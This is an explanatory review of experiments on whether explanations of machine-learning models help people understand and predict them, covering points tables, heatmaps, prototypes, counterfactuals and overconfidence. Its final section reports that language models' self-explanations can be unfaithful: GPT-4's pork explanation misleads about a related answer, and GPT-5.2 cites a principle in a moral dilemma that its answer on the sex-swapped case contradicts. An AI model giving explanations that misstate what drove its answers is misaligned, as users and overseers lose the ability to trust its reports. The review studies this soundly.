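The imitation matters more in the counterfactual test, because a change counted as correct only if it altered the *network's* output. Suppose a tree splits wines at an alcohol level of 11. A person who understands the tree perfectly might move a wine from 10.9 to 11.1 without changing the network's output. People who saw rules did make smaller changes than people who saw weights, so some of the gap between 26.8% and 43.6% may reflect how closely the tree imitated the network rather than how well people understood the tree. If the tree were itself the model, as in the loan example, any change that altered its output would count as correct.

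These participants were also a selected group, since they had passed questions that checked whether they understood the screen and the explanations. Of the 640 people who answered those questions, 300 (47%) failed.

### Simulating the reader

To find out why the formats differ, Bin Rawshan and colleagues first asked 24 students to think aloud while using them. They identified seven strategies. With weights, some students multiplied and added approximately, while others ignored the exact numbers and judged by overall impression ("alcohol is high, and that counts in favour"). With rules, students followed the tree from one threshold to the next. For counterfactual questions, students could work backwards from the calculation or the impression, or change a measurement enough to cross a threshold in the tree. Some repeated a change they had made before.

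The last two shortcuts can go wrong in the loan example. Suppose an applicant has low debts and a missed payment, earns 26,000 and has just started a job. Removing the missed payment crosses the first threshold in the tree and would reverse the decision for many other applicants. For this applicant, it only raises the total from −3 to 0, so the lender still refuses the loan.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues then built a computer simulation of a reader, the Cognitive XAI-Adaptive Model (CoXAM), which chooses among these strategies. It remembers facts better if it has used them often and recently. It also finds a decision harder when the evidence is mixed. For weights, it measures the clarity of the evidence as

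clarity = |sum of the contributions| / sum of their sizes

Suppose an applicant has an income of 35,000, a missed payment, three years in the job and no debts. The contributions are +2 for the income, −3 for the missed payment, +1 for the years in the job and −1 for the threshold. They add up to −1 and their sizes add up to 7, so the clarity is 1/7. A second applicant with a missed payment and large debts, but no points for income or years in the job, would have contributions of −3, −1 and −1, and a clarity of 5/5 = 1. The lender refuses both applicants, but the simulated reader would be slower and less reliable with the first.

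The simulation values each strategy by its chance of success minus the cost of the time it takes:

V = U − γT

*U* is the probability of a correct answer, *T* is the time in seconds, and *γ* is how much accuracy the reader would give up to save a second. For readers who had seen both formats of the wine model, following the tree took 9.1 seconds and judging from the overall impression of the weights took 11.1. The simulation selected the tree even though it was slightly less accurate. Because the tree saves 2 seconds, the simulation selects it whenever 2*γ* is greater than the loss of accuracy.

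The simulation suggests reasons for some of the results. A person who forgets one threshold in a tree can lose the whole path, but can forget small details and still have a general impression of which measurements count for or against an output. For wine, where the numbers were large, the simulated reader was more accurate using such an impression (73.3%) than using approximate calculation (48.1%). For mushrooms, calculation was more accurate, at 62.7% against 52.8%. In about 43% of the counterfactual questions about rules, the simulated reader repeated an earlier change, which was quick but usually the least accurate strategy.

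CoXAM's forward accuracy was within about 1.8 percentage points of people's on average, and the two were highly correlated across the 12 conditions (r = 0.91). The match was looser for counterfactual questions, with a typical error of 5.5 points. But Bin Rawshan and colleagues had first fitted the simulation to each participant's answers, so a close match is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about new people would be. It shows that these strategies *could* produce the results. Bin Rawshan and colleagues recommend using CoXAM to form hypotheses and then testing them on people.

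### Models that compare a case with examples

Some image classifiers are supposed to be interpretable because they compare new images with stored examples. ProtoPNet, for instance, stores ten small image patches, called prototypes, for each of 200 bird species. It looks for similar patches in a new photograph, scores each match, and predicts the species with the highest weighted total. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each step whether the photograph contains a patch similar to the prototype.

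*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested both on people recruited online, most of whom had little experience of machine learning. It compared them with BagNet, another classifier that is interpretable by design, and GradCAM, a post-hoc method for ordinary neural networks. BagNet and GradCAM explain predictions with heatmaps of the image. Each of the 19 experiments had 50 people. In one task, people saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the right one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The study hid the species' names to stop people from relying on what they knew about birds.

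| | GradCAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that people believed | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions that people believed | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Right species picked from four, when the model was correct | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. In the harder task, people did better with GradCAM, a post-hoc method, than with any of the three classifiers that are interpretable by design. This advantage disappeared when the underlying model was wrong, and people using GradCAM picked the right species only 26.4% of the time in those cases.

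People also took a forward test on BagNet, in which they predicted the model's output. BagNet always predicts the species whose heatmap has the highest total, so they only had to find the reddest of four images. They did this 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. The rule is simple, but the heatmaps for the leading candidates seem to look much the same to people.

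ProtoTree's results have a different cause, which is that participants judged similarity differently from the model. They answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example tree correctly, so most of them knew how a decision tree works. But their ratings of how similar two patches looked had almost no relation to the model's similarity scores (a correlation of 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Kim and colleagues found no significant relation for ProtoPNet either.

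This is the best case so far for Pinto and Paquette's claim about plausibility. "This part of the bird looks like that one" relies on the reader to see the likeness. Readers who don't see it can accept that the model rated the patches as similar, but they can't tell which patches it will rate as similar in the next photograph. In the loan table, even an implausible rule such as "a missed payment: +1" states exactly when the point applies. So an explanation may need to agree with the reader's judgement when it relies on that judgement to convey its content, which is a much narrower claim than the original one.

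*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that Kim and colleagues' tests were unfair to prototypes. Participants did not see the similarity scores that the models use, and they saw the prototypes sorted by species, although many of these models do not sort them that way. It also argues that people's fine-grained ratings of a vague idea like similarity are unreliable. These are fair reasons to doubt the exact figures. However, Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because people in their pilot studies could not cope with the originals. ProtoTree, for example, has 511 decision points and takes up to ten steps to reach a prediction, so participants had to make only the last two decisions. The full explanation would have been more faithful but is very unlikely to have been easier to understand.

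People's ratings of their own understanding barely reflected any of this. The average was 3.7 before the task, between "fair" and "good", and 3.8 after it. It fell only to 3.5 when people learned their scores.

### Does it help that the model is interpretable?

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) compared linear regression and a decision tree with black-box models on public policy problems in *It's Just Not That Simple*. According to Xuan and colleagues, participants had to anticipate a model's output or identify its most important feature. Bell and colleagues did not find the interpretable models superior, and concluded that a black box may be just as explainable to the people who use it.

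They suggest two reasons. First, interpretable models have their own weaknesses as explanations. For example, people tend to assume that the feature at the top of a tree is the most important. Second, more information about a model can confuse people, which fits the finding that people who saw eight weights for the apartments did poorly. However, showing that interpretable models have no important advantage would require a non-inferiority test.

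A smaller experiment favours the interpretable model. In *Outcome-Explorer*, Hoque and Mueller (2021) built an interactive diagram of a causal model, in which arrows show how variables affect each other and the outcome. A variable may affect the outcome only through a second variable. If somebody fixes the second, changing the first has no effect on the outcome.

Eighteen people without machine learning expertise used the diagram for one task and SHAP's feature attributions for another. Both tasks used the same kind of causal model. Participants had to reach a target, such as a lower house price, with as few and as small changes as possible. On average, they made 5.68 changes to variables that had no effect when using SHAP and 3.00 when using the diagram, a 47% reduction. The total number of changes fell from 12.74 to 10.21, which was not a significant difference, because people with the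 diagram spent more of their effort trying out the variables that mattered.

People using SHAP kept changing variables even when the chart scored those variables' importance as zero. Some thought the variables might matter later or have indirect effects. They were wrong about this model, but the suspicion was sensible, since income mattered in the invented loan refusal despite its score of zero. The diagram could show that a variable had no connection to the outcome, which a zero in a feature attribution can't show.

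### Letting people explore

The diagram also let people experiment, which may have contributed to its success. Xuan and colleagues report a 2019 study by Cheng and colleagues, who tested different ways of presenting a university admissions algorithm. Both interactive displays and displays that revealed the algorithm's workings improved people's objective understanding. But people who saw the workings did not *feel* that they understood more, possibly because there was too much information. This is the reverse of the diet app experiment, in which an empty explanation made people feel that they understood.

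Interaction doesn't always help. *Conception et évaluation d'interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique* (Bove, 2023) tested 80 people who knew little about AI or insurance. They had to explain to an imaginary customer why a model had given her a particular price for car insurance. The basic screen showed how much each fact about her had contributed to the price. Other versions added background information, let people explore how the price would change with different facts, or did both. The participants then answered 22 questions.

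| | Correct answers out of 22 | Satisfaction (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| With background information | 15.49 | 4.68 |
| Without it | 14.34 | 3.96 |
| With exploration | 14.68 | 4.53 |
| Without it | 15.13 | 4.11 |

Both additions made people significantly more satisfied, but neither significantly improved their understanding. The gain from background information was close to significant (p = 0.06). With about 40 people on each side and this much variation between them, the study could reliably detect only gains of about 1.7 correct answers or more, so it could easily have missed a real gain of 1.15. People who could explore did slightly worse, so there is no similar hint that exploration helps understanding. The claim in Bove's abstract that both additions improve "intelligibility" is true only if intelligibility includes satisfaction.

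### One example or several

Bove's second experiment had a clearer result. A model judged Swann, a freelance designer, unlikely to repay a loan, and 109 people saw counterfactual examples of what would have changed that judgment. One group saw a single example, a second saw several, and a third also had tools for sorting and comparing them.

On seven questions that all three groups could answer, people who saw one example got an average of 4.16 right, people who saw several got 5.14, and people with the comparison tools got 5.0. Both improvements over the single example were significant. Seeing several examples seems to have helped people understand what kind of information a counterfactual provides. They did not do better simply because they had more of the answers in front of them, since the questions about particular changes concerned an example that every group had seen.

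The tools for comparing examples did not improve understanding. On a longer set of 14 questions, people with the tools got an average of 9.66 right and people without them got 9.78. Only the group with the tools was significantly more satisfied than the group that saw a single example.

A second example would clarify the first for the loan applicant with an income of 26,000 and debts of 12,000. If the letter about an income of 30,000 added "or debts of 10,000 or less", the applicant would also have a reason to check what the lender had recorded.

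Both of Bove's experiments used post-hoc methods to explain models, so they are evidence about the presentation of explanations, not about interpretable models themselves. The results can still be relevant to interpretable models, because a lender with a simple points table also has to decide how many counterfactual examples to put in a letter.

### The whole truth or nothing but the truth

Keeping an explanation short means leaving something out. Lage and colleagues describe a 2013 qualitative study in which Kulesza and colleagues varied the soundness (telling nothing but the truth) and completeness (telling the whole truth) of explanations in a recommendation system. In that study, completeness was important for people to build accurate mental models.

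That seems to conflict with the advice to give up completeness when explaining a model to lay people, and with the apartment experiments, in which people who saw all eight of the model's weights were the worst at predicting its output. The studies differ too much to settle the question, since one concerned recommendations and the other required mental arithmetic with large numbers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the model's workings until the user asks for them, but they have not tested this compromise.

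A lender can fully explain one refusal without describing its whole model. It could list the four facts it used about the applicant, the points for each, and the total needed. The applicant could check this list for errors, and reading it would not take long, since an extra line took readers about a second in Lage and colleagues' experiments.

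## Does a correct explanation lead to a correct understanding?

A lender can correctly list every reason for refusing a loan and still leave the applicant with a false idea of how it decides. Two experiments with 200 people each suggest that such misunderstandings are common. In one, fewer than half of the people who saw fully correct explanations learned to predict the model well. In the other, most people drew conclusions that the faithful explanations they saw did not support. Correctness still mattered, since people who saw badly inaccurate explanations could hardly predict the model at all.

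### Highlights that miss the target

Researchers can only estimate how faithful an explanation of a complex model is, so Baer and colleagues used a simulated AI in their curve experiment. Each curve was a randomly wandering line of 200 points with a peak or a valley added somewhere along it. The curve was labelled A if the added shape was a peak and B if it was a valley. The line already had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so the added one was hard to find without help.

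The help was a coloured highlight, which one group of participants saw directly over the bump. For the other three groups, Baer and colleagues moved it left or right so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the bump. They added the same noise and blurring to every highlight to imitate a real feature attribution, so the groups differed only in where the highlight was.

Each person made 20 predictions and learned the AI's decision after each one, then made another 20 without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. All 200 participants had at least a bachelor's degree, but 134 reported no technical background.

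| Share of the highlight on the bump | People | Average accuracy | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

People shown highlights that were 70% or 55% correct did clearly worse than people shown fully correct highlights. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive.

Baer and colleagues think there may be a threshold between 70% and 100%, below which further errors make no difference. A steady decline fits the results about as well. Accuracy fell by similar amounts at the first two steps, and after that it was only 4.4 points above guessing, so it could not fall much further.

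A highlight with 70% of its area in the right place helped surprisingly little, probably because moving the highlight changes the shape inside it. A highlight that slides to the right of a peak or to the left of a valley covers mostly a falling line, so someone who looks only inside it would see much the same thing in both classes. Every group saw highlights, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the inaccurate ones misled people or just didn't help them.

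### Predicting without knowing the rule

Of the 51 people with correct highlights, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test questions right. The probability of doing this by guessing is about 0.6%, so nearly all of those 23 must have learned something. Most of the others scored close to 50%. With the 70% and 55% highlights, nobody got more than 15 right. Errors in the explanation seem to have reduced the number of people who caught on, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

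Only 12 of the 23 good predictors named the rule when asked what pattern the AI used. Nine described a different pattern, and two said they had found none. Perhaps some had learned to recognise the right shapes but couldn't put them into words. Others may have had a wrong theory that usually gave the right answer, like someone who ignores half of the loan table and still predicts 15 of the 16 kinds of applicant correctly. One open-ended question can't separate these possibilities. Naming the rule was a better sign of understanding than predicting well, since 12 of the 14 people who named it also predicted well.

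It is unclear why so many people failed when shown a correct highlight. Six of the 51 described only the highlight and not the curve underneath. One, for example, wrote that the AI "focused on the hot areas", which is true but doesn't help anyone tell class A from class B.

Like the rules about what aliens eat, this rule was arbitrary, because nothing people know about the world connects a peak with the letter A. Twelve people still learned it well enough to apply it and put it into words.

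### Where to look and what to look for

Earlier studies with real explanation methods found no clear link between faithfulness and understanding. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), the largest of those that Baer and colleagues compare with their own, tested six feature attribution methods on 1,150 people recruited online. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's outputs and then predicted its output for seven new ones. Most groups saw heatmaps on the images they studied, but nobody saw them on the test images. One group had no heatmaps, and another had fake ones that marked eye-catching parts of the image regardless of the model.

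The benefit of heatmaps depended heavily on the task. The first model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. Averaged over the three tests, people without heatmaps predicted 62% of its outputs, and people with the best heatmaps predicted 82%. For a model that sorted leaves into two plant families, the figures were 75% and 85%. For a model that often confused two species of fox, both figures were 60%.

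Colin and colleagues estimated faithfulness by deleting the pixels that a heatmap marked as most important and measuring how far the model's score for its answer fell. A larger fall counts as a sign of a more faithful heatmap. But the methods with better faithfulness scores did not help people more, and if anything helped slightly less.

Colin and colleagues suspect the trouble is that a heatmap shows *where* the model's evidence is, but not *what* it is. For the huskies and wolves, it is enough to see that the model relies on the background. But if a heatmap marks a fox's ears, the reader still doesn't know whether the model responds to their length, shape or colour. To check this idea, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that the heatmaps helped less when the regions were more alike. People in the curve experiment faced the same problem,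 because even with a perfectly placed highlight they still had to work out that peaks and valleys mattered.

The two studies do not really contradict each other. As Baer and colleagues point out, the six methods differed in appearance and complexity as well as in faithfulness, and the differences in their scores may have been too small to matter. The scores also only estimate faithfulness, and Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the scores favour methods that blank out parts of an image in the same way as the test does. It seems that large errors in an explanation do real harm, while a slightly better faithfulness score is weak evidence that readers will understand more.

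### What four faithful explanations leave out

In both studies, people had to work out a rule from highlights. Xuan and colleagues tested a more basic skill, knowing what can and can't be learned from an explanation. All of their explanations came directly from simple models, a logistic regression or a decision tree, so they were faithful by design. Of the 200 participants, 79% had no or negligible knowledge of machine learning algorithms.

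Each participant saw four types of explanation, each for a different patient and disease. For each explanation, they judged one statement about what it showed and another about what it left out. The correct answer for the second statement was "cannot infer".

| Explanation | What it showed | What it left out | Correct about what it showed | Recognised what it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | A chart of how one patient's prediction changes as two measurements vary | How important those two measurements are | 85% | about 24% |
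| Feature importance | How much the model relies on each measurement overall | Whether a higher value raises or lowers the risk | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | The smallest change to two measurements that would reverse one patient's prediction | How important those two measurements are | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | The formula or the tree itself | Which measurement mattered most for this patient | 50% | about 27% |

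(The percentages marked "about" are what Xuan and colleagues' regression model implies.)

The decision surface and the feature importance chart were the easiest to read, but they misled more people than the counterfactual did. People who saw the full model did worst at judging a statement about what it showed. They were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, even though the model contained everything they needed to judge the statement.

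In the last column, people did worse than guessing (33%) with every explanation except the counterfactual. This was partly because they were reluctant to answer "cannot infer", which they chose for an average of 1.9 of the eight statements, although it was correct for four. The figures imply that they chose it for about 28% of the statements where it was right and 19% of those where it was wrong, so they could barely tell when it was right.

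### One sentence, two models

For a patient at high risk, one of the counterfactual explanations was that the model would have predicted a low risk if the patient's glucose level had been 150 and body mass index (BMI) had been 29. Participants then judged whether glucose and BMI were the most influential of the seven measurements in this patient's result. The explanation mentions only these two, which makes "yes" a tempting answer.

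Two invented models show why a correct explanation doesn't guarantee a correct understanding. Both add up points and predict a high risk if the total reaches a threshold. The example patient is 62 years old, with a glucose level of 160 and a BMI of 35.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 5 points | 0 points |
| Glucose above 155 | 1 point | 3 points |
| BMI above 30 | 1 point | 3 points |
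| Threshold for high risk | 6 | 3 |
| The patient now | 7, high risk | 6, high risk |
| With only one of the two lowered | 6, high risk | 3, high risk |
| With glucose at 150 and BMI at 29 | 5, low risk | 0, low risk |
| A 30-year-old with the patient's present glucose and BMI | 2, low risk | 6, high risk |

The explanation is true of both models. In Model 2, only glucose and BMI matter. In Model 1, age contributes five of the patient's seven points, but the explanation leaves out age. A reader who concludes that glucose and BMI matter most will expect the 30-year-old to be at high risk too, and will be wrong if the patient's doctor uses Model 1.

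Some readers of the same explanation may also make the smaller mistake of thinking that losing weight alone would be enough, but in both models the patient has to lower both measurements. Xuan and colleagues used the claim that weight loss is enough as one of their false statements about what the explanation *did* contain.

### Why people read too much into explanations

Xuan and colleagues suggest that confirmation bias plays a part, because people may assume that a measurement that affects one prediction must also be the most important. Prior knowledge could make this worse. Many people have heard that blood sugar and weight are linked to diabetes, so the false conclusion sounds right. If so, the plausibility of an explanation can lead people to misunderstand it. The experiment did not test this, since it had no version with implausible measurements.

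A broader cause is the **illusion of explanatory depth**. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people overestimate how well they understand things like tides and rainbows, and rate their understanding lower after trying to explain them. People who can name the parts of a system tend to assume they know how the parts work together. People also overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen, and they rarely practise explaining complicated things. It is hard to tell when an explanation is complete, so they don't notice when theirs is incomplete.

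Chromik (2021), in *Human-centric Explanation Facilities*, reports a test of this illusion with explanations of a model. He and four co-authors asked people to imagine lending money through a website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with the borrower's predicted chance of default. Colours showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the prediction. People could also load new examples and invent borrowers. Forty people took part under supervision and 107 online.

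After exploring the explanations, participants described in writing how the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions, and then saw which answers they had got right. At each stage, they rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7.

| Average rating of own understanding | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions alone | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
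| After writing an account of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Supervised participants got 2.85 of the eight questions right on average and online participants got 2.66, when guessing would have given 1.86. So they had learned something, but much less than they thought. The online group finally rated their understanding lower than before they saw any explanations.

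The supervised participants' ratings fell from 4.60 to 3.95 after they tried to write down what they knew, before anyone had told them how they performed. This is better evidence of an illusion than the later drop, which isn't surprising because participants had just learned that they got most of the questions wrong. The online participants spent about four minutes less on the writing, and their ratings hardly changed. The experiment doesn't show whether the explanations helped, since nobody answered the questions without them.

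Six of the supervised participants thought aloud, and their comments show how the mistakes arose. They understood the explanations of single predictions but found it hard to judge how typical these were. One conclusion was that self-employed people in rural areas were at high risk, which "does not make sense". Participants who drew conclusions like this overlooked other facts, such as gender, that also affected the prediction. In such a case, an explanation could seem implausible *because* the reader had misunderstood it, which is the reverse of what Pinto and Paquette propose.

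### How people fill the gaps

According to *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022), people understand a model's behaviour much as they understand each other's. They expect a chain of causes in which something in the world shapes how the actor sees the situation, which then leads to the action. They also expect a contrast, a situation in which the actor would have behaved differently. If an explanation omits part of this, people supply it themselves.

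Their example is a model that judges whether restaurant reviews are positive. It labels "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and an explanation highlights the word "Mexican". The highlight shows which word caused the label but not how the model interpreted that word. One reader might assume that the model responds to nationalities and expect the same result for "Best Indian". Another might assume that it responds to kinds of food and expect the same result for "Best fish". Neither assumption comes from the explanation, and at least one of these readers may be wrong about what the model will do.

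This argument comes from earlier psychology, not from an experiment, but it fits Xuan and colleagues' results well. A feature importance chart shows that glucose matters but not whether it raises or lowers the prediction, so people assume the direction they expect.

Jacovi and colleagues also conclude that faithfulness is useful but not strictly necessary, which many researchers would dispute. They call an explanation successful if the reader's mental model never conflicts with the AI's later behaviour. By this standard, the nine people who predicted the curves well but described the wrong pattern had understood the AI until they met a curve on which their theory failed. The standard is reasonable if the aim is to predict familiar cases. It is less satisfactory for a refused loan applicant who needs to show which fact the lender got wrong, because a false reason won't help them do that even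 if it predicts the refusal.

People can also misread highlighted text, even when they only have to interpret the colours. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers how important a highlighted word had been to a model. The colour was supposed to show this directly, but people's ratings also depended on the length of the word, the length of the sentence, the colours of the other words, and how many examples the person had already seen.

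A follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), used 150 sentences from Wikipedia and found that the words next to the rated word also affect how people interpret its importance. It focused particularly on words that belong together, such as "Tokyo marathon". A person who reads these as one unit may find it hard to judge the importance of "Tokyo" separately.

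### Do readers notice?

Misreading an explanation would do less harm if people felt unsure when they did it. Xuan and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. People who were right about what an explanation showed were more confident than people who were wrong. But when a statement was about something the explanation left out, people who wrongly answered "true" or "false" were more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer". This difference was statistically significant for the feature importance chart and for the model itself, but not for the other two explanations.

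Some of this could come from the answer options. A person who is unsure may choose "cannot infer" and report low confidence without noticing that anything is missing. But the least confident quarter of participants chose that answer only slightly more often than average (1.95 times against 1.88), so this probably isn't the whole reason.

A designer would not have discovered this problem from people's ratings of the explanations either. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the decision surface 2.3 points easier to understand than the full model, but about three quarters of them read too much into it. A background in science or technology helped people judge what an explanation showed, but did not significantly help them recognise what it left out. More educated participants did somewhat better at both.

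Baer and colleagues asked participants to rate five statements, such as that they understood how the AI worked, and compared the ratings with how well participants predicted the AI. Averaged over the four groups, the ratings correlated strongly with each other (0.65 to 0.83) but weakly with accuracy (0.24 at most). Squaring 0.24 gives about 0.06, so the best of the five ratings accounted for about 6% of the differences in how people ranked on accuracy. Among people with the 55% highlights, 37% agreed that they understood the AI, although their group had predicted it little better than by guessing. Among people with correct highlights, 59% agreed.

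The correlation was somewhat higher for people with correct highlights, between 0.28 and 0.43 depending on the statement, and mostly close to zero in the other groups. For the 70% and 55% highlights, this is weak evidence that people are bad at judging themselves, because their scores varied only slightly more than guessing would produce. The standard deviation in these two groups was 13 percentage points, and it would be about 11 if everyone guessed all 20 answers. With the 85% highlights, some people did well and others did not, but most of the ratings still did not distinguish them.

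Even with correct highlights, the ratings were informative mainly for people who predicted well. Among the 28 who scored below 80%, correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.10. A lender that surveyed its customers would therefore learn least about those who had misunderstood the letter. These subgroups are small, and Baer and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

### What might help

Researchers have proposed more remedies than they have tested. The simplest one tested is to correct the display. Schuff and colleagues tried two corrections for highlighted text and found that these could compensate for the effects of word length and repeated exposure on how people read the colours. The corrections do not fix what people infer from the colours.

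Some evidence also supports having people test themselves. In Chromik's study, writing an account of the model made supervised participants more modest about their understanding, and seeing their results did the same for both supervised and online participants. 85% of the supervised participants and 69% of the online participants agreed that the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding. But nobody took a second test, so it is unknown whether they then learned more about the model or only became less sure of themselves.

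A second example can rule out a false conclusion. If the patient in the earlier example also learned that they would have been at low risk at age 50, they would know that age matters and that the true model can't be Model 2. This fits Bove's finding that people who saw several counterfactual examples of a loan decision answered more questions correctly than people who saw one.

Both Chromik and Jacovi et al. recommend letting people explore a model so that they can discover their own mistakes. The results so far are mixed. Chromik's participants could change any fact about an imaginary borrower and see the new prediction, but still got fewer than three of the eight questions right. To find a mistake this way, a person has to suspect one and think of a case that would reveal it.

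The most obvious remedy is to state what the explanation does not show. Xuan and colleagues discuss this but did not test it, and they doubt that it would be enough, because an explanation leaves out too many things to list and people might not know how to apply the warning. In their experiment, people saw a feature importance chart with a note that it showed how important each measurement was "overall". Most of them still drew conclusions about whether a higher value would raise the risk. But the note described only what the chart contained, so a direct warning such as "this chart does not show whether a high value is good or bad" might work better.

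They prefer to combine explanations that fill each other's gaps. A feature importance chart beside the counterfactual would show whether glucose and BMI matter most to the model overall. This too is untested, and it could replace one misreading with another, because the chart was the explanation whose limits people were least likely to recognise. Readers might stop overrating glucose but start making false assumptions about the direction of its effect.

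For the loan applicant with an income of 26,000, a warning would need only two sentences: "An income of 30,000 would have been enough. Other facts about you also counted, and a change in one of them might have been enough too." A lender could send this version to half of a group of volunteers and the original letter to the other half, then ask both halves whether income was the only thing that mattered. It should also ask a question that the letter does answer, such as whether an income of 30,000 would have led to approval, to check whether the warning just makes people answer "cannot infer" to everything.

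## Can people predict a language model from its own explanations?

A language model's plain-language explanations of its answers often help other language models predict what it will answer next, but it is much less clear that they help people. The 28 volunteers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* became far more confident after reading a model's explanations, but their prediction accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%.

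Suppose the lender replaced its points table with a language model. The model might refuse the applicant who earns 26,000 and add, "This income is too low to support the repayments." That sentence is easy to understand, but the model generated it like all its other text, one likely word at a time, and this process doesn't guarantee that income affected the refusal. With the points table, the lender could have checked the reason against the points.

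Language models usually explain themselves either by giving reasons after the answer, called a post-hoc explanation, or by writing out steps before it, called **chain-of-thought** reasoning. Those steps can affect the answer, but so can factors left out of them. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset, and concluded that people can't trust self-explanations in general.

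One way to check the lender's sentence is to work out what follows from it. If the low income caused the refusal, the model should approve the same applicant with a high enough income.

### From an explanation to a prediction

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this kind of check into a measure called **counterfactual simulatability**. It has four steps:

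1. A language model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Language models write new questions that the explanation seems to bear on.
3. A reader sees the original question, the answer and the explanation, and infers how the model will answer each new question. If the explanation doesn't imply any answer, the question drops out.
4. The model answers the new questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the reader's.

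The explanation then gets two scores:

precision = correct predictions / remaining questions

generality = 1 − average similarity between two remaining questions

For example, a model might answer "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explain that all birds can fly. Here are five new questions with invented answers.

| New question | Reader's inference | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can sparrows fly? | Yes | Yes |
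| Can penguins fly? | Yes | No |
| Can ostriches fly? | Yes | No |
| Could a robin cross a river without a bridge? | Yes | Yes |
| Can bats fly? | Can't tell | Yes |

The question about bats doesn't count because bats aren't birds. The reader predicted two of the other four answers correctly, so precision is 2/4 = 50%.

One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to take the share of their distinct words that appear in both, ignoring common words such as "can". The questions about sparrows, penguins and ostriches share the word "fly", so each pair of these has a similarity of 1/3. The question about the robin shares no words with the others. The average over all six pairs is (3 × 1/3 + 3 × 0)/6 = 1/6, so generality is 1 − 1/6 = 5/6. This explanation covers varied questions but misleads the reader on half of them. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the two scores were almost unrelated.

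Readers had to follow the explanation wherever it applied and use their own knowledge only to fill gaps, such as whether a penguin is a bird. So even readers who knew that penguins can't fly had to predict that the model would say they can, if the explanation implied it. This procedure depends on people being able to understand and apply an explanation they find implausible.

### The first results

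Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. Online workers who had passed a qualifying test read explanations of the models' answers to yes/no questions about general knowledge. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5, and for GPT-4 it was 81% with chain-of-thought reasoning and 84% with post-hoc explanations.

GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it isn't. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it would mislead a reader about how GPT-4 answers a related question.

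A score of 80% is hard to judge without a baseline. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so a reader who just gave the true answers might have done almost as well.

A separate check shows that the readers did use the explanations. Chen and colleagues took questions that the model had answered correctly and made it justify the wrong answer. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, which is below chance. Readers could have marked the new questions as unpredictable if they couldn't make sense of the justifications, but they seem to have understood them well enough to make the wrong predictions they implied. This is some evidence against the claim that people can understand an explanation only if it is plausible, although nobody asked these readers how plausible they found the justifications.

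Other people rated how factually correct and coherent the models' ordinary explanations were. These plausibility ratings barely correlated with precision (0.02). Noisy ratings would weaken any correlation, but the raters agreed with each other much more closely (0.38). So more convincing explanations were not noticeably better guides to what the model would do.

### Adding the missing baseline

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested predictions made with and without explanations. They turned records of patients, employees, bank customers and others into short descriptions and asked 18 language models a yes/no question about each, such as whether the patient has heart disease. A seventh of the questions were moral dilemmas. Another language model then predicted the first model's answer for a similar case that differed in at most two facts. The study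 used five language models as predictors, on 7,000 pairs of cases.

To allow for readers with little room to improve, Mayne and colleagues divided each gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An improvement from 70% to 80% is a normalised gain of 0.10/0.30 = 33%, because it removes a third of the errors.

Explanations from all 18 models improved predictions, with gains ranging from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% after normalising. By task, the gains were largest for predictions of diabetes (43%) and smallest for the moral dilemmas (6%).

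Some explanations were also badly wrong. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% left all five readers with the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men, which contradicted that principle.

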